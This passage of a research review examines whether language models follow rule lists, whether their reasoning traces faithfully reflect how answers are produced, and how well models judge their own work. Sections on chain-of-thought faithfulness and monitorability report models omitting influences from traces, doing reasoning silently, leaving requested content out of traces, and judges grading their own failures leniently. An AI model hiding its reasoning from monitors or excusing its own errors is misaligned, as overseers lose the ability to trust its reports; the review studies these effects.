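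*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) provides the closest evidence that models can have information without using it. The paper studies requirements that a question implies. In a well-known example, many models asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Probes on the activations of two open models detected whether such a requirement applied, with 94.5% accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B.

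The researchers then ran each question again with the requirement stated explicitly and copied an activation from that run into the original one. In Qwen3-14B, the copied activation multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by almost 600 on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had practically no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the requirement but doesn't pass it on to the decision.

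There are other possible explanations. The probe may have detected the difference in wording between questions with and without the requirement. The copying involved only one layer of the model, and the decision may depend on others. The more useful result for self-check lists is that GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose from 76.5% to 94.1% when the question stated the requirement in a sentence. Self-check lists already state their rules explicitly, so this kind of failure should be less common there.

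*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that in the usual setting, where a model writes an answer, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes of the activations. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the activations contain information missing from the text. Agarwal reports that a probe predicted which ingredients the recipe model would leave out slightly better than the ingredients' average omission rates did. But the model in that test left out garlic in only 19% of dishes, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients 90% of the time. The result probably describes a different version of the model.

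### Competing goals, the latest request and unused rules

Models that remember these rules may still break them because another goal takes priority. In Unfinished-Bench, telling agents to persist raised violations of document rules by 11 points, although the rules stayed the same. This is better evidence than the agents' written reasons, which may not be their real ones.

DriftBench also fits this explanation, though less clearly. Under pressure, models broke or stretched 26% of the limits on budgets and other resources but only 4% of the prohibitions. A request to add one more component naturally strains a budget. But only seven of the 234 rules were resource limits, and the data don't establish that pressure affected some types of rule more than others.

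A model may also give too much weight to the latest message. Flash-Lite broke a rule in 42% of its first proposals. This rose to 79% after the first request for improvement, and to only 87% after three more. Kruthof argues against this explanation because models reacted very differently to identical requests. But models can differ in how readily they defer to a user, so the variation doesn't rule it out.

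Unfinished-Bench is better evidence that recency alone is not enough to make an agent follow a rule. An agent reads the internal document after it receives the user's request, so a rule in the document is more recent. Yet even without instructions to persist, agents broke those rules about seven times as often as rules in the request. They seem to have given more weight to what the user said than to what they read later. Some of the gap may instead have arisen because, when the rule was in a document, agents also had to work out which items it covered.

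Not all models favor the user over the system prompt. Of the eight models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested, three followed a rule more often when it was in the system prompt than when both rules were in the user's message, and three followed it less often.

Finally, a model may recite a rule on request but fail to consider it while writing. If so, a reminder during the work should help. In some DriftBench runs, the model had to go back over the brief after its second and fourth answers. The knows-but-violates rate fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 76% to 72% for Flash-Lite and from 93% to 92% for Llama-3.3-70B. Kruthof also tried more specific reminders, in which a second model named any rule that the latest answer clearly broke. With these reminders, Flash-Lite's rate fell to 50%, but the three other models in this test showed no clear improvement.

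Reminders worked much better in MMMT-IF, the test with questions about images, where repeating the rules eliminated almost 90% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures. The models and scoring were different, but the rules in MMMT-IF were also mostly about form, and the user's questions did not conflict with them. A reminder probably helps most when a model has overlooked a rule, and least when following the rule means giving the user less of what they asked for.

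## Does the checking in a model's reasoning change its answer?

Models with reasoning traces often check a draft in writing. These written checks may not change the answer, and a model may be able to do some checking without writing anything.

### Checking without writing

Some self-check lists tell the model to check every rule silently and then reply. For a model with a reasoning trace, this can mean writing the check in the trace and leaving it out of the reply. But if the model answers directly, or leaves the check out of its trace, the whole check has to happen in the computation that produces each token.

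A model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's activations. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, has 64 layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write an intermediate result and continue from there.

Models can still do a lot within this limit. In Anthropic's experiment with rhymes, the model internally represented a rhyming word before it wrote the line. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recently measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. Both times are estimates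 for people, so they describe the problems' difficulty, not the models' speed.

An instruction to check silently could therefore have some effect on the strongest models. But a model that answers directly has no draft in its context to check, whereas a competition problem is there from the start. Choosing a rhyme in advance is also a much smaller task than working out a whole email and comparing it with six rules.

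A silent check also leaves no evidence. 凤凰网科技 reports that when AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning traces, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. If a model is told to check silently and its trace contains no check, it may have checked without writing it down or skipped the check. A developer who wants to know whether the check happened should leave out the word "silently".

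### How researchers test a trace

A trace can mislead a reader by omitting something that determined the answer, or by including steps that had no effect on it. Researchers call a trace faithful if it matches what produced the answer, and they have several ways to test this.

One method is to insert a hint and see whether the trace mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested reasoning models by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in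 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

These rates depend on the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that faithfulness changes with where the cue appears and how it is presented. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes a broader version of the method, in which researchers change something in the model's environment and test whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model behaved differently.

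Hint tests show that traces omit influences, but they provide little evidence about the steps a trace does contain. A model could fail to mention the professor and still find and correct a real arithmetic error in the same trace.

Researchers test whether reasoning steps affect a model's answer by editing the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the trace for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a variant in which researchers make the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step and see whether its answer changes. It also warns that training a model to be more faithful by one measure may not make it more faithful by another.

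A third approach is to follow the answer inside the model as it writes the trace. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this with nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each step, they measured the probability of the correct answer by converting the model's activations into next-token probabilities. They counted the model as committed to that answer if its probability was above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had already appeared in the trace.

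One problem asked which of five students had the greatest average speed. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the correct name a probability of 0.97 from the first step, then calculated the speeds over ten more steps. Across all models and problems, commitment and the written answer matched at 61.9% of steps. The figure ranged from 4% to 92% depending on the model and the type of problem, so the average is a poor guide to any one task.

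There is less public evidence about the strongest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its safety framework reports.

OpenAI says its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, but warns that this may change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make models monitorable are already weakening, some faster than they expected. Both statements are about whether a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable. A reasoning trace could be good enough for that and still contain many checks that don't affect the answer.

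### How often a check finds a mistake

Checking takes up much of a typical trace on a mathematics problem. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), human annotators labelled the sentences in DeepSeek-R1's traces on 38 problems from the SAT, an American college admission test. They classed about a fifth of the sentences as verification, such as "Let me double-check my calculations".

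*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often such checks find anything. The researchers collected traces from four models on four sets of mathematics problems and had GPT-5 label each step. Steps in which the model commented on its own reasoning often made up at least a third of a trace. In Qwen3-8B's traces, 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the result and changed nothing.

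How much the models checked also had little to do with how much they needed to. All four reflected most on MATH500, which is easier than the competition problems in the sets Long and colleagues compare it with.

Long and colleagues then built a system to stop unnecessary rechecks. When a model begins a recheck, the system looks up similar ones from earlier traces, and if those rarely found a mistake, it inserts a short text that steers the model to the next step. This cut tokens by up to 20.3% while keeping accuracy about the same. The result is better evidence than the labels alone that many of the rechecks were redundant, because it shows how accuracy changed when some were removed.

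But the system was selective, so its success doesn't mean that a model could drop every check. Between 5% and 15% of rechecks found a mistake. If each recheck had an independent 5% chance of finding one, a trace with twenty rechecks would have a 64% chance of correcting at least one mistake. The real chance is probably lower, since mistakes are likely to cluster in hard problems, but checks that rarely succeed individually can still be worthwhile over a whole trace.

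A recheck that changes nothing may also be a real check, as when the model counts the 38 words of the manager's email and leaves it unchanged. GPT-5's labels can show which rechecks led to no correction, but not whether the model made a careful comparison or only wrote a sentence that sounds like one.

### Steps that appear to be empty

Li, Yang and colleagues argue that many written checks have little effect on the model's answer. They found 168,302 mismatches between what the model had written in its trace and what it seemed committed to. In 58% of these, the probability of the correct answer changed by less than 0.02 during the step. They call these *confabulated steps*. In one example, a model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 from the first step but wrote more than thirty further steps, including "Let me verify by tracing the path".

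Li, Yang and colleagues examined 314 cases containing 1,704 of these steps. The model's committed answer never changed during a step, and in 90.1% of the steps its probability moved by less than 0.001. They reason that real verification would sometimes lead the model to revise its answer, so they take the absence of revisions as evidence that the steps were vacuous.

But the way the researchers selected the steps almost guarantees this result. They counted a step as confabulated only if the probability of the correct answer hardly changed. If a model had found a mistake and switched to the correct answer, the probability would have jumped, and the step would have gone into a different category. The average probability in the selected steps was 0.85, and an answer that probable remains the most likely one after a change of 0.02. A successful check of a correct answer also leaves the probability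 almost unchanged. The researchers would therefore have seen almost no revisions even if the model had carefully verified every step.

Experiments that changed the trace partly avoid this problem. In 2,088 cases, the researchers cut the trace at a confabulated step and made the model answer immediately. The model was right 7.8 percentage points more often than when they cut the same trace at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than when they cut it one or two steps away from the confabulated step.

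The larger difference is unsurprising, because the researchers cut at the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable, while a random cut could come before the model had found the answer. Both comparisons are between cut traces, so they don't show how much accuracy the model would have lost compared with finishing the trace.

In a more direct test on 1,733 cases, the researchers replaced the text of one confabulated step with text of the same length from another problem's trace and left the rest of the trace unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Replacing a nearby step instead lowered it by 2.0 points, and replacing a random one lowered it by 2.1. On average, then, accuracy did not detectably depend on the text of the confabulated step, but it depended only slightly on the text of any other single step.

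The effect also varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Replacing a confabulated step raised accuracy by 9.7 points on puzzles about tracking objects and lowered it by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. At least some of the supposedly empty steps on PrOntoQA were therefore contributing to the answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding checking. On 40 problems from each set, they appended "Wait, let me verify each step..." to the model's finished trace and let the model continue. Average accuracy rose by 20.0 points for Qwen 3.5 9B, 9.6 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 3.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.7 for Gemma 3 27B. On PrOntoQA, however, Llama's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 65.0%.

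A written check can change a model's answer, for better or worse, but the largest gains may have had another cause. Llama rose from 0% to 40% on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. The score of zero suggests that Llama had often failed to give a usable answer, and the extra text may have helped it finish its answers rather than find mistakes.

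### The same model with and without a trace

The problems in these experiments have one correct answer, which the model can work out in its trace before it replies. A rule such as "use no commas" applies to the wording of the reply, which may not appear in the trace. Even if the model drafts its reply in the trace and checks the draft, the check only helps if the model then copies the draft accurately.

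Comparing different models makes it hard to measure the effect of a trace on rule-following. In the ten-rule test, o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o, but the two differ in more than the use of a trace. Senthil Kumar (2026) avoided this problem in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* by using Qwen3, a family of open models that can answer with or without a trace. A signal in the prompt's template turns the trace on or off, while the model and the request stay the same.

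Five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models answered the 541 IFEval prompts in both modes. Code removed the trace and checked only the final answer. The table shows the all-rules pass rate for some of these models and the share of prompts that each passed in only one mode.

| Model | Trace off | Trace on | Passed only with trace | Passed only without trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
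| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

The reasoning trace slightly lowered the pass rate of every Qwen3 model and slightly raised that of most Hunyuan models. Results with and without the trace differed on 10% to 20% of prompts for Qwen3 and 19% to 24% for Hunyuan, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

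Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 rule types by how the reasoning trace affected Qwen3's compliance with them. Compliance consistently fell for nine types, which the paper calls *precision* rules, including writing entirely in lower case, using no commas, ending with an exact phrase and repeating the request word for word. It mostly rose or stayed the same for five types, called *planning* rules: the number of words, the frequency of a letter, highlighted sections, placeholders and the first word of a given paragraph. The other eleven had no stable pattern. With the trace on, the per-rule pass rate rose by 5.3 points for planning rules and fell by 8.5 points for precision rules.

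The Qwen3 results determined the groups, so the difference between the groups in Qwen3 proves little. The Hunyuan models are a better test because Senthil Kumar assigned the groups before looking at their results. All four showed the same pattern, improving by 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning rules and falling by 5.3 to 9.6 points on precision rules.

The pattern is better supported than the names of the groups. Rules about the number of sentences, paragraphs or bullet points also seem to require planning, but the trace had no consistent effect on them in Qwen3. Developers therefore can't assume that a trace will help with every rule that involves counting.

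In the manager's list, the 40-word limit is a planning rule, while the ban on commas and the fixed closing sentence are precision rules. If the manager turned on the reasoning trace in one of these models, the email would be more likely to stay within 40 words, but also more likely to contain a comma or end with the wrong words.

### Why exact rules get worse

Part of the reason is length. With the trace on, Qwen3's answers were 11 to 67 words longer on average, and a longer answer has more places for a forbidden comma. The median length hardly changed except in the smallest model, so the increase came mostly from a minority of much longer answers.

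When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on precision rules shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3, while the gain on planning rules remained between 3.6 and 4.7 points. The comparison excluded between 42% and 76% of the pairs, depending on how closely the lengths had to match. It probably exaggerates the role of length, because breaking a rule can itself change the length. For example, a model that gives one response instead of the required two writes a shorter answer, so the comparison may leave out that failure.

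Another part of the loss seems to arise before the model writes its trace. Senthil Kumar took cases where Qwen3 satisfied a rule in only one mode and copied activations from the successful run into the failed one. Each copy replaced the output of one part of one layer while the model read the prompt, and the model then wrote a new answer. For 52% of the 156 failures on precision rules, at least one such copy fixed the answer. In those cases, the signal that turns on the trace had apparently changed how the model processed the request enough to make it break the rule.

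For planning rules, the experiment copied activations in the other direction, from a run with a trace into a run without one. In 31% of 59 failures, at least one copy repaired the failure. The lower figure suggests that the benefit for planning rules depends more on what the model does while writing the trace. But the two groups contain different kinds of failure, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

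### Mentioning a rule in the trace

Senthil Kumar also tested whether a trace that discusses a rule leads to an answer that follows it. Senthil Kumar split each trace into overlapping passages and used a small model trained for web search to score each passage's relevance to the rule. The trace's relevance was its highest passage score. In 49 of 50 test examples, the correct rule scored higher than a randomly chosen one, so the score does depend on what the passage is about.

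A trace's relevance to a rule had almost no correlation with whether the model followed the rule. The correlation was 0.02 for planning rules, −0.05 for precision rules and 0.15 for the rest, and even 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in compliance. On planning rules, the most relevant traces came from 39 cases where the model broke the rule with the trace on but satisfied it with the trace off. In these cases the model discussed the rule and then broke it, much as the DriftBench models broke a brief they could recite.

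This is evidence about mentioning a rule, which may not involve checking it. A passage that restates "no commas" could score as high as one that searches a draft for commas. The most relevant passage was most often in the first third of the trace, where a model is probably going over the request, whereas a check of a draft would come later. If most of the mentions were restatements, their small effect is unsurprising and is weaker evidence about real checks.

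The measure is also uncertain. When Senthil Kumar used a simpler similarity measure, the correlation for precision rules was 0.21 instead of −0.05, and the most relevant passages came later in the trace. The result for planning rules is therefore more reliable than the one for precision rules.

Turning off a trace removes planning and drafting as well as checking, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of checking. To isolate it, researchers could adapt the replacement test that Li, Yang and colleagues used on reasoning problems. This would mean finding the passages where a model compares a draft with a rule, replacing them with unrelated text and seeing whether the model breaks the rule more often. None of the studies described here did this. IFEval's prompts have at most three rules each, so the results also don't show whether a trace becomes more useful as a list grows.

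### Tasks that require a trace

Written steps are likely to matter more on harder tasks. If a task is too hard for a model to do silently, the model has to write at least some of the working, and its answer will depend on it. Emmons and colleagues give this reason in the title of their 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Traces on easy problems may therefore be a poor guide to those on hard ones.

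Traces help models solve problems. Li, Yang and colleagues tested 35 combinations of model and task, and average accuracy rose from 27.0% without a trace to 68.6% with one. But they also found that commitment and the written answer tended to match less often on tasks where the trace helped more (a correlation of −0.42). This seems to contradict Emmons and colleagues, since it suggests that traces are less faithful on tasks where models depend on them more.

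The contradiction depends on a single set of problems, ProsQA, which consists of planning puzzles with invented words. Without ProsQA, the correlation is 0.09 and could easily be due to chance. On ProsQA, models scored close to zero without a reasoning trace and above 94% with one, yet some seemed committed to the right answer from the first step. A model that had the answer that early should have been able to give it without a reasoning trace.

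The measurement may be flawed. When the researchers removed the answer's direction from one model's activations, the model wrote "ump" over and over, which suggests that they were tracking only a fragment of an invented word. Another word in the puzzles, "wumpus", contains the same fragment, so a high probability for "ump" might mean only that the model was about to write one of these words. ProsQA is therefore weak evidence against Emmons and colleagues.

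Their argument also fits the results for rules. A model can apply a ban on commas at each word as it writes, so it has little need for a trace. A word limit requires a running total over the whole text, which is harder to keep without a trace, and word limits are among the rules where compliance improved when the trace was on. On a self-check list, a written check, if it matters at all, is most likely to matter for rules that need this kind of tracking.

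However, models need a trace for fewer and fewer tasks. A model that can solve a 40-minute competition problem without written working may also be able to keep to a word limit without counting in its trace. The model could then follow more of the rules while its trace gave less evidence of how it did so.

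## Can a model find its own violations when asked to look?

When asked to check its work, a model has a finished answer to compare with its rules, but it can still overlook violations or report ones that don't exist.

### Missed violations and false alarms

In a second pass, the software usually sends the model a new prompt with the task, the rules and the finished answer. The model writes a verdict on each rule, then rewrites the answer to remove the violations it reported. The software can repeat this until the model reports no violations, up to a set number of rounds.

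Suppose the office manager sends back the email about the budget meeting, which has 38 words and one forbidden comma. If the model finds the comma, it can replace it with "and" and stay within the 40-word limit. Overlooking the comma would be a *missed violation* and would leave the email unchanged. The model might also raise a *false alarm* by miscounting the email as 44 words and reporting that it is too long. It might then needlessly delete the sentence thanking the staff, making the email less courteous.

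False alarms are a bigger problem on long lists, where most rules are usually satisfied. As an illustration, take answers with 40 rules that satisfy 97% of them, and a checker that catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of satisfied rules. The average answer then looks like this:

| | Number of rules | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satisfied rules | 38.8 | 1.9 | 36.9 |

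The checker judges 94% of the rules correctly, but 73% of the violations it reports are false alarms, because satisfied rules outnumber broken ones by 32 to 1. It would have to flag fewer than 2% of satisfied rules for false alarms to be no more common than correct reports.

Whether this check improves the answer depends on the revision. If the model repairs every real violation it finds and its needless edits do no harm, the average number of violations falls from 1.2 to 0.5. If more than 37% of the needless edits break a rule, the answer gets worse. Repeating the check until it finds nothing also works poorly because, if false alarms are independent, this checker reports at least one violation in 87% of answers that have none.

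### Early results on self-correction

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version of this procedure in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model replied to a harmful request, criticised its reply using one principle from a short list, and then revised it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or exaggerated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, revising without a critique worked about as well. An improved second answer is therefore weak evidence that the model found the fault in its first one, because a reminder of the principle and another attempt may be enough to produce the improvement.

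In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its solutions to school mathematics problems without telling it which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-4 started with about 21 right solutions for every wrong one, so wrongly changing even a small share of the right ones could outweigh its corrections. The paper also notes that some earlier successes had relied on the known answer to decide when the model should stop revising.

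Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning traces, in which rechecking is common and occasionally corrects a mistake. Reasoning also helps models judge finished answers. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rank answers by how well they followed instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GLM-4.6's agreement with the human ranking fell from 0.42 to 0.28 when its reasoning was turned off. The 2023 result therefore doesn't settle what current models can do. Rules may also be easier to check than mathematics, since a rule against commas specifies exactly what to look for.

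### Extra passes on lists of up to twelve rules

Vasileva also tested whether extra work would raise a model's limit, meaning the number of rules at which fewer than half of its answers follow all of them.

In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were told to plan before writing. A control group had the same output allowance but no instruction to plan. The instruction made practically no difference. According to Vasileva's fitted formulas, models in both groups satisfied 64% of rules on eight-rule lists. The two stronger models always wrote the plan and DeepSeek did so 56% of the time, so the models were not simply ignoring the instruction. They may already have been planning in their reasoning traces.

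In the second experiment, the same three models got each answer back with a request to check and revise it. The share of answers that satisfied every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, and stayed the same for Claude. Vasileva estimates that revision lets a model handle one or two more rules before it reaches its limit.

DeepSeek may have improved mainly because the second pass gave it another chance to finish, rather than because it found violations. It had often run out of tokens before finishing its first answer. The experiment compared the revised answers with a single pass, not with a second attempt made without checking. A few of the second passes also failed, so the two sets of answers don't match exactly.

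In the third experiment, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as a success if any of the five answers satisfied every rule. Allowing five attempts also raised the limit by one or two rules. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts 83% of the time, a gain of 53 points. The models' largest gains were 22 to 24 points, where independent attempts would have produced gains of 51 to 54.

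The five answers almost always had different wording, but they tended to fail on the same prompts. Vasileva concludes that models repeat their failures. The prompts may cause some of this repetition, because every attempt fails when no text can satisfy the list. Even the modest gain depends on a program that recognises the successful answer, since a model choosing among its own five attempts could pick the wrong one.

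### How many violations judge models find

A second pass can't repair violations that the checker misses, so it is limited by the accuracy of judge models. *When Instructions Multiply* compared GPT-4o's verdicts on whole answers with the results of code-based checks.

| Rules | Answers passed by code | Answers passed by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

GPT-4o must have passed at least 57% of the faulty answers to five-rule prompts and at least 56% of those to ten-rule prompts. The gap between GPT-4o's judgments and the code's grows with the list mainly because more answers are faulty. But a faulty answer to a ten-rule prompt usually breaks more rules, so it should have been easier to reject.

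Newer judges have higher accuracy, but this can mislead when most rules are satisfied. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) collected 141 answers by a small model, and people labelled each of the 653 rules across those answers as satisfied, partly satisfied or broken. Judges labelled between 77% and 86% of the rules correctly, but a program that always answered "satisfied" would have scored 85%. Only three of the eleven combinations of model and reasoning setting did better, by less than a percentage point.

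The judges found many of the broken rules, which a program that always answers "satisfied" would never do. Lee, Koh and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for each of the three labels and averaged them. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that a judge finds with the share of its uses of that label that are right. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, averaged 0.64, compared with 0.31 for always answering "satisfied". Most judges did worst on partly satisfied rules, which they usually marked "satisfied".

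Verdicts also changed when the same judge graded the same answer again. Over five runs, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave more than one verdict on 14.7% of the rules, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning did so on 2.9%. Haiku's consistency didn't make it more accurate than the other strong judges, because a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

The benchmark by Wen and colleagues allows a rough estimate of both kinds of error. It has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 rules each, and the answers break about a quarter of the rules. The table gives each judge's F1 score on broken and satisfied rules, and the last two columns give error rates estimated from those scores. These estimates are approximate because they assume each score was calculated over all the rules together, whereas Wen and colleagues averaged the scores over examples.

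| Judge | F1, broken rules | F1, satisfied rules | Violations caught | Satisfied rules flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.74 | 0.92 | 68% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.68 | 0.91 | 60% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 54% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 37% | 4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.85 | 19% | 6% |

The checker in the 40-rule example uses Gemini 3 Pro's estimated rates. On this benchmark, about 80% of the violations it reports would be real, because broken rules are common, but on the 40-rule list only 27% would be. A person with the annotators' error rates would do little better on that list, finding 0.8 violations and raising 1.9 false alarms on average. As answers improve, a reported violation becomes less likely to be real unless the judge also becomes more accurate.

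Stronger models from late 2026 may well make fewer errors than these. But their answers will probably contain fewer violations, and Wen and colleagues found that stronger models' answers were harder to judge.

### Stricter prompts and missing material

A developer can make a checker stricter by changing its prompt, but this may replace missed violations with false alarms. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 whether each of 820 answers satisfied every rule in its instruction, which had two to ten rules. The table's percentages are shares of the 429 faulty answers and the 391 correct ones.

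| Method | Faulty answers passed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt with two examples | 81% | 0.5% |
| Optimised prompt with step-by-step checking | 10% | 44% |
| Debate between three roles | 27% | 15% |
| Separate prompt for each rule | 19% | 13% |
| Separate checks, with code where possible | 5% | 5% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4.1 accepted nearly every answer. With the optimised prompt, it caught most of the faulty answers but also rejected almost half of the correct ones. Neither prompt makes it a good checker for a second pass, since the first would leave most faulty answers unrevised and the second would lead to revising many answers that needed no change.

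GPT-4.1 had particular trouble with word counts, which it tended to estimate. Having it write a program to count the words mostly solved this. Su and colleagues' full method produced 23 false positives, meaning faulty answers that passed. In these cases, GPT-4.1 altered the answer while copying it into the program, so the program correctly passed a text that the user would never receive.

Judges may also find it harder to notice missing material than material that doesn't belong. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four small and medium-sized models worked mathematics solutions, some with a necessary step deleted and others with an invented fact added. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 29% of the invented facts but only 5% of the deletions. However, Madiraju asked the models whether the answer followed, so a judge could reasonably pass a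 solution whose missing step was obvious. On a self-check list, a rule such as "include the order number" names what may be missing, which should make the omission easier to notice.

### Are models lenient with their own work?

The pass rates measured by code match GPT-4o's scores elsewhere in the study, so GPT-4o was apparently grading its own answers in the comparison with code. It may have been lenient because the answers were its own, or because it was a weak judge in general.

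Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated the two explanations. They had twelve models each judge answers from all twelve against rules that code can check. For each judge, they measured how often it marked a broken rule as met in its own answers, and divided this by the same rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means the judge treats both alike. A judge that marks 30% of the broken rules as met in its own answers, and 20% in unrelated models' answers, has a ratio of 1.5.

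The table shows the ratio for some of the judges, with 95% confidence intervals. The IFEval rules concern text. In LiveCodeBench, the judge decides whether a program would pass a given test.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) |
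| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. So for rules like those in the manager's email, there is some evidence of leniency, but in most models it is small or uncertain.

The effect on code was much larger for some models. GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it judged 97% of the tests correctly and rarely passed other models' failing code, so even a modest error rate on its own code gives a large ratio. GPT-5 may also have passed its own failing code because it misunderstood the problem both when writing the program and when judging it, rather than because it preferred its own work. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after they control for item difficulty, but a problem can be hard for one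 model and easy for the others. Whatever the cause, the model overlooks more of its own mistakes, and that matters more to someone deciding whether to let it check its own work.

How strictly a model checks an answer also depends on where the answer appears in the conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rated an action more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when the prompt presented it without an author. The bias was strongest for actions the models had just generated. A developer who wants a stricter check could therefore put the answer in a new conversation.

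*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) gives some support to the idea of a blind spot. Phalod asked five small models whether their own multiple-choice answers were right, and measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Qwen-7B scored 89% on difficult science questions but only 67% on questions about common misconceptions, where TinyLlama scored 36%. A model that has learned a misconception is likely to rate an answer based on it as correct. Phalod did not have the models judge anyone else's answers, so these results don't show whether models are more lenient toward their own.

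Some models are not lenient when they judge their own text. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) asked twelve models to write personal texts, such as a dating profile, given three facts about a person. Each model then classified the claims in its own text, and Claude Opus 4.7 classified them independently. The table shows the share of claims that the model and Opus each classified as unsupported.

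| Model | Its own audit | Outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Six of the twelve models were clearly stricter with themselves than the judge was. Across all twelve, the judge tended to find more unsupported claims in the models that reported fewer (a correlation of −0.60). With only twelve models, the 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no such relationship. The study looked at unsupported claims about people, not at a list of rules.

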